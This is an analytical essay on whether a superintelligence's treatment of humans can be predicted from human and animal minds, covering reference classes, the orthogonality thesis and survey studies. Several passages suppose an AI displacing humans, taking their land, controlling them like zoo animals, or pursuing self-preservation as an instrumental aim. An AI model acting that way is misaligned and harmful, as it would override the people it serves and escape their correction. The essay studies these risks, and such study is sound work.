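# Predicting how a superintelligent AI would behave from the minds we already know

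## The argument from known minds to a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an artificial mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one yet, so people who want to predict how one would behave often look for patterns in the minds of humans and other animals that might extend to a more intelligent mind. Scott Sumner, an economist best known for a blog on monetary policy, did this in a 2025 conversation with Nate Soares at LessOnline, a gathering of bloggers and their readers. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. The blogger Peter McCluskey reports in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025) that Sumner thinks agents become more ethical as they become more intelligent, and is cautiously optimistic that this pattern will hold for AI after it passes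 human level.

Sumner gave a fuller version to the podcaster Liron Shapira at the same event, in Doom Debates' *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025). His reasoning seems to follow the philosopher Richard Rorty, who rejected moral realism, the view that moral truths hold regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. Rorty thought a moral claim could be true only in a weaker sense that depends on a society and its history. Sumner still expects wiser minds to correct moral mistakes, so he thinks an AI that fails to absorb its makers' values may well have better ethics than one that absorbs them. If the Nazis had built an AI, for example, one that escaped Nazi values would feel more for Jews than one that shared them. Psychopaths seem to be a problem for this view, since some of them are clever, and Sumner's position implies that something is missing from their cognition. He is arguing mainly against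 people who are very confident of doom.

Many people besides Sumner share this idea. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that AI systems would become more moral as their performance improved. Pessimists also argue from known minds. They observe that the most intelligent species on Earth pushed many of the others aside, and infer that a superintelligence would do the same to humans. Their conclusion is the opposite, but their reasoning has the same form and is open to the same questions.

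### The form of the argument

Logicians call that form a statistical syllogism:

1. A share *x* of the members of class F have trait G.
2. This case is a member of F.
3. So the chance that this case has trait G is *x*.

Almost all flights land safely and this is a flight, so it will almost certainly land safely. Unlike in a deduction, both premises can be true and the conclusion still false. The class F is the reference class, the set of past or known cases someone uses to predict a new one. The share *x* is the base rate. A passenger who knows nothing else about the flight can use the base rate as a prior, which is the probability one gives a claim before looking at evidence specific to the case. If the captain then announces that an engine has failed, the passenger has such evidence and should move away from the prior.

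Sumner's argument needs slightly more than a constant share of ethical agents across intelligence levels. He claims that *x*(*i*), the share of agents at intelligence level *i* who behave ethically, rises with *i* among the agents on record. He hopes it keeps rising up to the level of a superintelligence, where there are no agents on record. The pessimist makes the same argument about the share of agents who displace less intelligent beings.

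The argument can fail at any step. For example, "ethical" describes a trait only loosely, so an AI that fits the description might still be scrupulous with its equals and careless of humans. This is McCluskey's main worry about Sumner's trend.

The share may also be wrong, most simply because someone hand-picked the cases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), called the Second World War a civilisation-scale test of whether intelligence and goals vary independently. He argued that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted the smarter and more thoughtful people. He described the Nazis with professorships as mostly mediocrities, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as rare exceptions. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), also looked at famous scientists and got the opposite impression. Darwin was humanitarian,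 Newton vindictive and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun amoral. A few scientists did real evil or backed it, among them the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and the physicist Philipp Lenard, both Nazis. Lenard had a Nobel Prize, so it is hard to call him a mediocrity. But Aaronson and Armstrong each chose names that suited the point rather than drawing a sample, and one can find names to support either a trend or the lack of one.

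A superintelligence may not belong in the same class as known minds in any sense that matters for prediction. Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), pictures a space of all possible minds in which humans make up one small, tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill may seem to have had vastly different personalities, yet their brains had the same layered cortex, types of neuron and neurotransmitters. Even an extraterrestrial would presumably be a product of evolution, so one could guess that it cared about food, injury or its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Humans and a superintelligence would both be "intelligent agents", but if Bostrom is right, the shared label gives little reason to apply a percentage found among humans to the machine.

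Sumner's treatment of psychopaths raises another problem. If a clever psychopath does not count against the trend because he lacks some part of full cognition, then "intelligent" has come to include a capacity for empathy, and the trend is true partly by definition. Anyone who applies the trend to an AI must then show that the AI is intelligent in this richer sense, and its ability to beat every human at mathematics and planning is no evidence of that.

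### One aircraft, several answers

Even when the trait is clear and the counting is honest, the syllogism can give several answers. Suppose a passenger wants to know the risk that a particular aircraft will crash, and that one flight in five million crashes across all aircraft, one in a million for this model, and one in twenty million for this airline over the past ten years. All three figures are correct and the aircraft belongs to all three classes, so the passenger gets three different probabilities. The passenger could narrow the class to this model as flown by this airline, but if the airline has flown the model only a few thousand times, even a record with no crashes is almost no help in estimating a risk that small.

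Predictions about a superintelligence depend on which class of known cases we compare it with. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the reference class problem, and it is severe here because a superintelligence would belong to several classes. It would be an intelligent agent, a human artefact, and a newcomer with a large advantage over the existing inhabitants. If today's methods lead to it, it would also be a product of training on human writing. A critic can always prefer a different class from the one used for a prediction, and any rule for choosing between them needs its own defence.

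Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that treating probabilities as degrees of belief does not avoid the reference class problem. If so, a prior about superintelligence still depends on a choice of class, even if it is only somebody's degree of belief. Philosophers usually treat the problem as one for frequentists, who identify probability with how often things happen, but Hájek finds versions of it in the other main interpretations of probability, including the subjectivist one. In *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* (2023), he gives a reason why the problem is hard to escape. The right class for estimating how long he will live depends on all the evidence relevant to his longevity, and it is unclear which evidence is relevant until one already has some probabilities.

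Roth and Tolbert, in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), argue that statistical tools can efficiently minimise the reference class problem for someone who predicts many individual probabilities at once, as an insurer might. The same tools cannot solve it for an individual case, such as the first superintelligence.

### The orthogonality thesis

A common reply to Sumner is that intelligence and goals are unrelated. Those who make it tend to cite Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could have almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine of enormous ability might, for example, aim only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

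The orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, as Armstrong points out while defending it. A mind that wants above all to be much less intelligent will not stay highly intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it could have become so. He therefore defends a restricted version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

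Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that Soares runs, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the orthogonality thesis in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment. He imagines aliens who credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip humans make. Humans would have no special difficulty estimating how many paperclips each plan would produce and searching for a plan with a high number. In its weak form, the thesis is that, since this problem is solvable, some possible agent solves it unpaid, simply because it wants paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent needs no twist, inefficiency or blind spot in its thinking, and that its job is exactly as hard as the paperclip problem itself. The strong form would be false if, for instance, an agent could go on wanting paperclips only by being too limited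 to notice how pointless they are, while an agent working for pay had no such limit.

In either form it is a claim about what can exist. Yudkowsky says explicitly that it concerns whether at least one such agent is possible in the whole space of designs, not whether any engineer would want to build it. One of his supporting arguments is that if a mind's design takes a million bits to write down, there are 2^1,000,000 possible designs, so the statement "some mind has property P" has that many chances to be true. He concedes that this works for any property. It applies equally to kindness, cruelty and a passion for stamps, so it gives no reason to expect one rather than another.

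### Possible minds and likely minds

The argument from known minds is used to set a prior over which minds are likely. It concerns P(*g* | *i*), the probability that an agent has goal *g* given that it has intelligence *i*, among the agents that some real process produces. The orthogonality thesis implies only that an agent with both *g* and *i* is possible, which leaves that probability almost entirely open. Similarly, a pack of 52 cards can be in any of about 8 × 10^67 orders, but the factory's order is a good bet for a new pack because a particular process filled the box.

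A correlation among known minds therefore does not refute the thesis. Imagine a group of 100 agents, half clever and half dull, in which 40 of the clever ones and 25 of the dull ones are kind. Every combination occurs, including ten agents who are clever and cruel, so the example is consistent with Bostrom's thesis. Yet learning that an agent from this group is clever should raise the estimated chance that it is kind from 65% to 80%. The thesis does contradict the view that Yudkowsky calls inevitablist, for example that a paperclip maximiser would be bound to reflect, find its goal stupid and come to value all sapient life. Sumner does not need a claim this strong, because a trend can have outliers, and he regards the Nazis as one.

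Aaronson makes much the same distinction. He grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with an IQ of 180 now care mostly about heroin. But he rejects the "practically-relevant version" of the orthogonality thesis. He proposes instead a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", the view that intelligence and goals can be separated, but that normally somebody has to work to separate them. This is a claim about likelihood, and it may well be wrong, but a defender of orthogonality cannot refute it by describing a mind that is merely possible.

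The thesis does not make the correlation worthless either, though people sometimes argue as if it did. They reason that goals can be almost anything and that humans could live with only a small fraction of them, so a superintelligence will almost surely have bad ones. This argument needs the further premise that building an AI amounts to drawing a goal more or less at random from all possible goals. One could try to show that training misses its target so widely that the result is effectively random, but that would require evidence about training. Armstrong observes that a specific team will build the first such AIs, by specific methods and probably with a narrow target in mind. He concludes that the thesis's relevance for designers is mainly "limited to a warning" that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Leonard Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* defends the thesis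 against its critics and likewise leaves open how hard it would be to give a very advanced system harmless goals on purpose.

Bostrom says prediction is still possible despite orthogonality. If the designers are competent, one can ask what goal they meant to give the machine. One can also work out which intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, would serve almost any final goal. And a machine made by copying a human brain in fine detail might inherit that person's motives. The argument from known minds is strongest in this last case, though Bostrom warns that the copying, or later enhancement, could corrupt the inherited motives. The less a machine's origin resembles such copying, the more the argument's advocates need other reasons to expect it to behave like a known mind.

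Some philosophers argue from intelligence to ethics without using statistics. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon noted in 2021 that superintelligence, on Bostrom's later definition, means greatly outdoing humans in "virtually all domains of interest". They argue that ethical reasoning is surely such a domain, so a superintelligent paperclip maker would see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong and would change its goal. Olle Häggström, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), replies that the machine could reflect on its goal but would need a standard for comparing it with others, and its standard is the goal it already has. It would judge whether keeping the goal or switching leads to more paperclips, and would usually keep it. He admits that moral realism leaves some of this unsettled.

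If Müller and Cannon were right, nobody would need a sample of known minds, since the chance of decent conduct would be close to 1 whatever humans and other animals had done. As things stand, evidence from known minds is still useful, and Häggström himself uses it at one point. He remarks that humans seem more prone than other animals to step back and question their lives, so, "extrapolating wildly", a superintelligence might do so even more, but he leaves the question open.

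To get a usable prior from this reasoning, a forecaster must first decide exactly what to predict and which agents to compare the AI with. The next step is to review the human and animal record and ask how many independent cases it contains. The forecaster must then consider whether the pattern would hold beyond the smartest agents on record, and whether an AI would share whatever causes the trait. The last steps are to add today's AI systems to the sample and estimate the probability.

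## Deciding exactly what is to be predicted

We have to define "good" before we can use what we know of existing minds to predict whether a superintelligence would be good. Bank robbers, for example, may divide the money fairly, and someone who studied only how they treat one another would find them highly cooperative. The bank's customers would want to know how the robbers treat people outside the gang.

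McCluskey divided Sumner's trend in much this way in June 2025. In *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* he breaks it into two claims, which we can call cooperation and inclusion:

- Cooperation: the entities that dominate the world will cooperate, partly because their ethical system is at least as advanced as ours.
- Inclusion: humans will be among those with whom they cooperate.

He gives cooperation a probability of more than 90%. It fits the trends that economists study, and he thinks the animal kingdom shows the same trend, since multicellular organisms came from single cells that cooperated. He gives no probability for inclusion but is much less sure of it.

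Inclusion presupposes cooperation, so the chance that both hold is

P(cooperation and inclusion) = P(cooperation) × P(inclusion | cooperation).

Suppose, for illustration, that cooperation has a 90% chance and that inclusion then has a 50% chance. The probability of both is 45%. If inclusion has only a 10% chance, that falls to 9%. Becoming certain of cooperation would raise the 45% only to 50%, so even strong evidence that clever agents work well together hardly changes the forecast that most people care about. The formula does leave out some good outcomes. For example, a single dominant AI with no equals to cooperate with might still look after humans because it wanted to.

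McCluskey's doubts about inclusion come partly from how people measure it. Fairly objective figures such as GDP and life expectancy are evidence about cooperation. Inclusion, however, concerns the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests an agent or society counts for their own sake. People judge changes in that circle by their current moral standards, so a series of fads would look like steady progress to whoever lived at the end of it.

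McCluskey also suspects that kindness to outsiders is partly a by-product of cooperation among insiders. His follow-up post, *Further thoughts on AI ethics* (2025), suggests that people sometimes protect animals to signal to other humans that they are cooperative in general. Care for a dog makes a better signal than care for an octopus, because a dog can show gratitude and other people notice how its owner treats it. He sees no obvious force that would lead superintelligences to send each other such signals. If he is right, superintelligences could cooperate with each other without being kind to outsiders, even if the two go together among humans.

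### Different kinds of good behaviour

"Cooperates with humans" is still a broad description, because an AI could be generous to humans and also be in charge of them. McCluskey remarks that children have lost much of their freedom to wander during his lifetime, almost as if they were zoo animals whose keepers put safety ahead of happiness, and he can easily imagine an AI treating humans like that. Many people would call that a disaster. So a forecaster needs to ask separately how much an AI would give up for humans and how much it would want to control them.

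Obedience to norms is also a separate trait. An official can do great harm by following bad rules, or may break a rule out of generosity to help somebody. Coherence is how far an agent's behaviour looks like the pursuit of one consistent set of goals. It leaves open what those goals are, though people tend to treat it as a virtue or a vice.

These differences show up in measurements of people. In *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour*, Böckler, Tusche and colleagues (2018) gave 332 adults a set of games, tasks and questionnaires. Some tasks measured altruism, for example by letting participants give money to a stranger or a charity. Others measured how much participants would pay to punish players who shared unfairly. The questionnaires asked how helpful and caring participants thought they were. Scores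 on these three dimensions were almost unrelated, with no correlation above 0.07 in any of the four rounds of testing.

Most of the participants also took up to nine months of mental training. Only the part on care and compassion made them behave more altruistically, and no part changed their willingness to punish. Every part made them describe themselves as better people, but these changes were unrelated to the changes in their altruistic behaviour. If a study found that clever people describe themselves as more helpful, that would therefore be weak evidence about whether they give more away or are more willing to punish. Punishing people who break a norm is also different from obeying it oneself.

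### Different measures of intelligence

Intelligence, the other half of the prediction, has the same problem. When psychologists report that some trait goes with intelligence, they usually mean scores on tests taken by people. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the factor behind this pattern *g*. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, point out that *g* describes a population, not any one agent. The usual statistical models also estimate a person's ability relative to a particular population, so the results do not properly carry over to another population, even one that takes the same tests. An IQ of 130 locates a person among other people, so it is hard to say what an IQ of 5,000 would mean.

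Animal species that do well on one problem-solving test tend to do well on others, as people do. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* notes that it is unclear whether the correlations across primate species come from a shared set of mechanisms, as they seem to among humans, or are spurious. "More intelligent" may therefore mean something different when we compare a person with a monkey than when we compare two people.

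Test scores also don't explain very well why humans dominate the planet. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes an earlier experiment in which children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about the physical world, though much better on social ones. Adults would have done better, but an adult alone in a forest has little of the power we associate with our species. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, innovations emerge from whole societies and don't depend on a particular inventor, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron. How fast they emerge depends on how sociable people are, how accurately they pass on what they know and how varied their ideas are. A civilisation can therefore become much more powerful while its members' brains stay the same.

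Optimists and pessimists often have different measures in mind. Someone who says smarter people are kinder is probably thinking of differences between individuals, while someone who says the smartest species displaced the rest is thinking of what humans achieved together, with farms, guns and ships. Both could be true, and neither would be evidence against the other.

One remedy is to define intelligence without reference to a population. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues plot an agent's success rate against task difficulty and take the area under the curve as its capability. They measure generality separately, by how consistently the agent solves tasks up to the difficulty at which it starts to fail. These measures can be applied to a person, an animal or a machine, although someone still has to decide which tasks to include and how to rate their difficulty. A superintelligence, as usually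 defined, would score very high on both measures. Few if any studies relate kindness to capability or generality as defined here.

### Trends within and between groups

Even after we choose one measure of conduct and one of intelligence, the trend may depend on whom we compare. A within-group trend describes how conduct changes with intelligence among members of one kind, such as humans. A between-group trend describes how it changes from one kind to another, such as from monkeys to apes to humans. The two trends can run in opposite directions.

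Larger species of mammal, for example, tend to live longer than smaller ones, but *Dog size and patterns of disease history across the canine age spectrum* (Nam, White and colleagues, 2024) notes that within a species, smaller individuals tend to live longer. *How Much Should We Weigh for a Long and Healthy Life Span?* reports that each doubling of a species' body mass goes with a maximum lifespan about 16% longer on average, yet a Saint Bernard lives just over eight years and a Chihuahua more than ten. Someone who knew only about dogs would therefore wrongly expect elephants to have short lives.

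The following table uses invented numbers to show how the same thing could happen with conduct. "Conduct" is the percentage of times an agent leaves a weaker being unharmed when the agent would benefit from harming it.

| Kind of agent | Intelligence of three members | Conduct of the same three | Average intelligence | Average conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30 | 70, 75, 80 | 20 | 75 |
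| B | 40, 50, 60 | 50, 55, 60 | 50 | 55 |
| C | 70, 80, 90 | 30, 35, 40 | 80 | 35 |

Within each kind, ten extra points of intelligence go with five extra points of conduct. From one kind to the next, average intelligence rises by 30 points and average conduct falls by 20.

Suppose a new agent has an intelligence of 110. If we treat it as an unusually clever member of kind C and extend the trend within that kind, we predict a conduct score of 50, better than any C on record. If we treat it as a typical member of a fourth kind and extend the trend in the kinds' averages, we predict 15. If we ignore the kinds and fit a single line through all nine agents, we predict 22. All three predictions use the same data and correct arithmetic. A psychologist who had studied only kind C could not have noticed the problem.

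Statisticians have names for two mistakes that people make here. *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research* explains that the atomistic fallacy applies a pattern among individuals to groups, and the ecological fallacy applies a pattern among groups to individuals. *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* recounts a classic case of the ecological fallacy, in which the sociologist W. S. Robinson found that US states with more foreign-born residents had higher literacy rates, even though foreign-born individuals were less likely to be literate. An optimist risks the atomistic fallacy by arguing that, because cleverer humans are kinder, a new kind of mind cleverer than humans would be kinder still. A pessimist risks the ecological fallacy by arguing from the fate of other species that the cleverest people must be the most ruthless.

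A third kind of trend is how one agent changes as it becomes more intelligent, as when a company upgrades an AI. This trend can't be inferred from the other two. For example, Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) note in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* that people with higher IQs tend to drink more alcohol, but that drinking doesn't make a person more intelligent.

Kievit and colleagues advise researchers to propose a mechanism and say at which level it operates. Suppose, for example, that clever people behave well because they think further ahead and understand that a good reputation benefits them. This mechanism would work among people who deal with one another repeatedly and can retaliate. It could produce a strong trend within the human species but give humans no reason to be considerate to mice, since a bad reputation among mice has no consequences. If this were the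 whole explanation, we should not expect the trend to cover a superintelligence's treatment of humans, unless humans could still help or harm it.

People are bad at this sort of reasoning even when they have all the facts. In experiments by Klaus Fiedler and colleagues, which Kievit and colleagues describe, participants read about a fictional university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men overall, but a larger share in each of its two graduate schools. More of the women had applied to the school that was harder to get into. Participants correctly identified each fact and still concluded that the university discriminated against women.

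### How people infer morality from intelligence

Myers and Everett examined whether people conflate the relevant traits when they think about machines, in nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in total. Participants typically read a short description of an AI and then rated it on several traits. In five of the studies, the description was of either an AI named OmegaAI or a man named Tom.

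In one study, participants read about a human or a machine that experts had found to be either extremely high or very low in intelligence. They rated the intelligent agents as more moral, whether human or machine, and the difference in intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. In another study, participants read that a pill had made a man superhumanly intelligent, or that a breakthrough in machine learning had done the same for an AI. Ratings of morality rose after the change, by 0.89 points more for the AI than for the man on a seven-point scale.

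These results might not show much confusion. The studies defined morality as a combination of making good decisions, caring about others, avoiding harm and knowing the right thing to do, and a more intelligent agent could well be better at the parts that involve knowledge. Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence from moral motivation in their last three studies. Competence covered understanding moral norms, predicting the good and bad results of an action, and explaining why the action was right or wrong. Motivation covered wanting to help, avoid harm and be fair. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

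Participants still expected the more intelligent agents to be better motivated. When different people read about agents of high and low intelligence, the difference in intelligence accounted for 50% of the variation in ratings of competence and 16% in ratings of motivation. When participants rated the same agent before and after a boost in intelligence, the boost raised the AI's motivation rating by about 1.1 standard deviations and the man's by about 0.6. When the final study asked directly how much the boost would change each trait, people again expected motivation to improve, but by about as much for the man as for the AI.

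More intelligence generally made participants trust an AI more, but its effect on how dangerous they thought the AI was varied between studies. In the final study, participants expected greater intelligence to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. They may have thought it would mean well but could also do more damage.

Myers and Everett call the inference a "moral illusion", which may be too strong, because the studies measured opinions about imaginary agents and did not test whether intelligent agents are in fact more moral. The five main studies recruited people in Britain through an online platform, so the results might differ in other countries. Some participants may also have assumed that an AI's developers would make it ethical, a reasonable assumption about some developers. Myers and Everett reply that in the studies where an agent's intelligence was boosted, the description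 mentioned only a breakthrough in intelligence. But someone who rates the same agent again after reading about a dramatic change may feel that the ratings ought to change. The studies that compared separate groups avoid this problem and found the same basic effect.

Whatever its cause, this inference makes vague predictions risky. Someone who hears that an AI understands ethics better than any philosopher is likely to assume that it also cares more about ethics. Human psychopaths seem to be a counterexample. In his follow-up, McCluskey cites an answer from the AI search engine Perplexity that psychopaths can empathise but usually do so only when it serves their goals or someone prompts them. An AI search engine is a weak source for a claim about expert opinion, but if the claim is right, psychopaths have much of the competence without the motivation. McCluskey takes this as a clear reason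 not to expect a moral circle to expand automatically.

A usable question has to specify the measure of intelligence, the behaviour, the beings affected and the temptation. For example, suppose an AI outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks and could take farmland that people depend on, at no risk to itself. How likely is it to leave the land to them? How powerful human groups have treated weaker ones bears directly on this question. Experiments in which people can keep money or give it to a stranger have some bearing on it. A study showing that clever people cooperate well with their equals has very little, though it would seem highly relevant if the question were only whether a superintelligence would be "good".

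## Choosing which agents to compare it with

No known agent fully matches the AI in the farmland question, so a forecaster has to use agents that match it in part. People in this debate draw on at least nine classes of agent. The table gives the prediction that each class suggests before anyone checks the record in detail. "Complex systems" are systems of many interacting parts, such as brains, economies and ecosystems.

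| Reference class | How a superintelligence would treat humans | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| All humans | Well or badly, depending on the circumstances | All humans share one evolutionary history |
| The cleverest humans | Better than most people would | They are only slightly cleverer than other people, compared with a superintelligence |
| Social mammals | Well, if it counts humans as part of its group | It might not count them |
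| All animals | With indifference, unless humans are useful or in the way | Most animals cannot reason about what they do |
| Species that became dominant | It would displace many of them | Few species qualify, and only one has built cities |
| Organisations | It would seek power over them, but also trade with them | Organisations consist of people and need them |
| AI systems so far | Helpfully for the most part, with some bad exceptions | Humans can still correct these systems or switch them off |
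| Complex systems in general | In ways that nobody expected | The surprise could be good or bad |
| All possible minds | With no concern for them | Nobody agrees on how to count minds |

Sumner's optimism rests mostly on the first two rows, while pessimists tend to cite the dominant species or the space of possible minds. People can also disagree about which cases belong in each row. Zachary Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) uses reference classes to estimate the risk from AI, including the fate of other species when humans arrived. A reader suggested that people facing AI would be less like mammoths or lions than like the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared. Those species lived much as *Homo sapiens* did, so they probably competed with them more directly than an elephant would. Freitas-Groff basically agreed, but found the base rate for human species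 very unclear. He thought it was probably similar to the rate for species in general, and he gave the species class more weight as a result.

Companies and governments seek power, which may look like evidence for the pessimist. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without destroying every competitor, because it may care at least a little about the welfare of people elsewhere. This is somewhat reassuring, though states also hold back because conquest is expensive and their own citizens may object. An AI that could take what it wanted at no risk would not have those reasons to hold back.

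### Rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach, who named the problem, proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. By this rule, the aircraft passenger should use this model's record with this airline, but only if that record is long enough.

Reichenbach's rule, which is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, works less well when two classes overlap and nobody has data on the overlap. Suppose a life insurer has good figures for Englishmen aged 50 and for people with tuberculosis, but none for Englishmen aged 50 with tuberculosis. Neither class is narrower than the other, so the insurer can't use the rule to choose between them. We have the same problem with a superintelligence. We have records of highly intelligent agents that are not artificial, and of artificial systems that are not superintelligent, but no artificial superintelligences exist. We have to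 drop one part of the description to get any data, and the prediction depends on which part we drop.

A less specific description of the AI brings in more data but makes the data less relevant. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which estimates how likely it is that AI systems are conscious, faces this trade-off. Its prior could represent the share of conscious systems in some class, such as all computers or all complex machines. A class that large would supply plenty of data, but much of it would be about machines that have little in common with a chatbot. The project avoided choosing a class by treating the language models of 2024 as a single system.

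The philosopher Wesley Salmon wanted classes to be homogeneous, meaning that no relevant way of dividing the class changes how common the trait is. If the trait is early death, a class that mixes smokers with non-smokers fails this test. But the condition covers every possible way of dividing the class, and *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* notes that nobody can verify it with finite data and computation. To treat humans as a homogeneous class, we would have to know that their conduct towards weaker groups does not vary with wealth, upbringing, fear of punishment or anything else that might distinguish them from an AI. It almost certainly varies with some of these.

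The right class to compare a superintelligence with depends on what we want to predict. A superintelligence would resemble humans in its ability to reason, today's language models in its hardware, and a large company in doing many things at once. Counting the resemblances will not help us choose, because most are irrelevant to the question. A whale looks more like a shark than like a bat, but the bat is a better guide to whether a whale feeds its young on milk.

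Whales and bats produce milk because they inherited the ability from a common ancestor. This suggests that it is better to choose agents that share whatever causes the trait. If species displace one another because they compete for the same resources, we should look at species that compete. If people are kind because of social instincts that evolution gave them, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues, then humans are a poor guide to any AI without such instincts.

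The causal rule is the most defensible of these, but it requires knowledge that we may not have. Someone who already knew what makes powerful agents spare weaker ones could ask directly whether an AI would have that feature, and would need a reference class much less. People use reference classes largely because they do not know the cause or disagree about it. The rule is still useful for rejecting classes. For instance, we may not know why people are kind, but we can be fairly sure that it is not because they have backbones, so "vertebrates" is not a good class.

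### Hájek's argument

Hájek's claim that the problem also affects Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, rests on a survey of the main interpretations of probability. Some interpretations have their own version of the problem, and others avoid it only in ways that have serious drawbacks.

The classical interpretation, which goes back to Laplace, defines a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases, so it depends on how we divide the possibilities into cases. The logical interpretation defines a probability as a measure of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, so it changes with the evidence we include and, in the best-known versions, with the language in which we state it. The propensity interpretation defines a probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. But one event can be an instance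 of several types of set-up, just as one man can be both an Englishman and a patient with tuberculosis.

Subjectivists, who include most Bayesians, can avoid the reference class problem if they require only that a person's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. But then they can't object to someone who is 99% sure that a superintelligence will be kind, or to someone who is 99% sure that it won't be, as long as each is consistent. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories, because they leave unclear why probability should guide what anyone does. Most Bayesians also want beliefs to fit known frequencies where there are any, but then they must say which frequencies, which requires a reference class.

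*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) makes the same point about medicine. Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors treat probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual patient. Devanesan replies that the hard part is deciding which objective facts should constrain those beliefs.

Hájek concludes that conditional probabilities are the basic kind. There may be a definite probability that John Smith will live to 61 given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, even if there is no unconditional probability that he will. Similarly, we could give one probability that an AI will be kind given that it is a clever agent, and another given that it is a newcomer with a great advantage, without contradicting ourselves. This seems right, but John Smith's insurer still has to charge him a single price, and a government deciding whether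 to allow superintelligence has to make a single decision.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), a reply to Hájek, argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because a probability is the output of a method of prediction, not a property of the event. A method is calibrated on a set of cases if its probabilities add up to the number of times the event happens. For example, a weather forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance on each of 100 days is calibrated on those days if it rains on 30 of them. Different methods are calibrated on different sets, so we should choose one that we can expect to be calibrated on the cases we care about.

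This advice suits a weather forecaster, who gets a new case every day, but it is much harder to follow for superintelligence, where the first case might be the only one that matters. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* largely concedes this, calling calibration too much to hope for when someone makes only a few high-stakes predictions and suggesting more aversion to risk then. A method's past success still gives some reason to trust it on a single new case, but nobody has a method with a record of predicting how new kinds of mind treat old ones. On the paper's account, without a trusted method we have what economists call Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody knows how to quantify.

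### Reference class tennis

When people cannot agree on a rule, they tend to argue about which comparison to use. *The Outside View isn't magic* calls this back-and-forth reference class tennis. One side insists that an example belongs in the class, and the other denies it.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that an advanced AI could be a tool that gives advice, much as Google Maps suggests a route but does not drive the car. In 2012, Yudkowsky called this reference class tennis. He argued that a powerful AI would differ far more from Google Maps and the restaurant review site Yelp than those two differ from each other. He added that plenty of software gives no advice at all, so one might suspect that the class was chosen to fit the conclusion. He also disliked people using such comparisons to end a discussion, though he thought Karnofsky had done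 so only a little. Karnofsky answered that the two of them seemed to disagree about how useful reference classes could be and how best to use them.

One reader said that Yudkowsky was playing reference class tennis too, with "conscious beings" as his class, and that there was no reason to expect an AI to behave like a character in science fiction. Yudkowsky had said that he preferred to discuss in detail how a particular design would work. Another reader replied that this puts AI in the class of things best predicted from details, ignoring the record of similar things, and that doing so sometimes leads to terrible predictions. Somebody answered that calling this a class is like calling bald a hair colour.

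Later events partly support both sides. The chatbots that became popular in 2022 mainly gave advice, as Karnofsky's comparison would suggest. But companies have since built AI agents that act on their own, and some software now drives cars. Anyone who had ruled out such systems by comparing future AI with software that advises people would have been wrong.

Yudkowsky's test is whether the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another. It is a good test, but it also counts against the pessimists' classes. A superintelligence would probably differ more from wolves, rats and Stone Age hunters than they differ from one another. A forecaster who applied the test strictly would have no classes left to base a prediction on.

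Some reference classes can be useful even though people can always suggest another. Forecasters in the tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock also had many classes to choose from, and those who used base rates tended to do better. But most of their questions had answers within a year or so, so they could learn which kinds of comparison worked, and nobody has had that kind of practice with superintelligence.

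### Averaging over several classes

A natural compromise is to use several classes and take a weighted average. If class *j* gives the trait a probability *p*ⱼ, and we give that class a weight *w*ⱼ, with weights that add up to 1, then the combined estimate is

P = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

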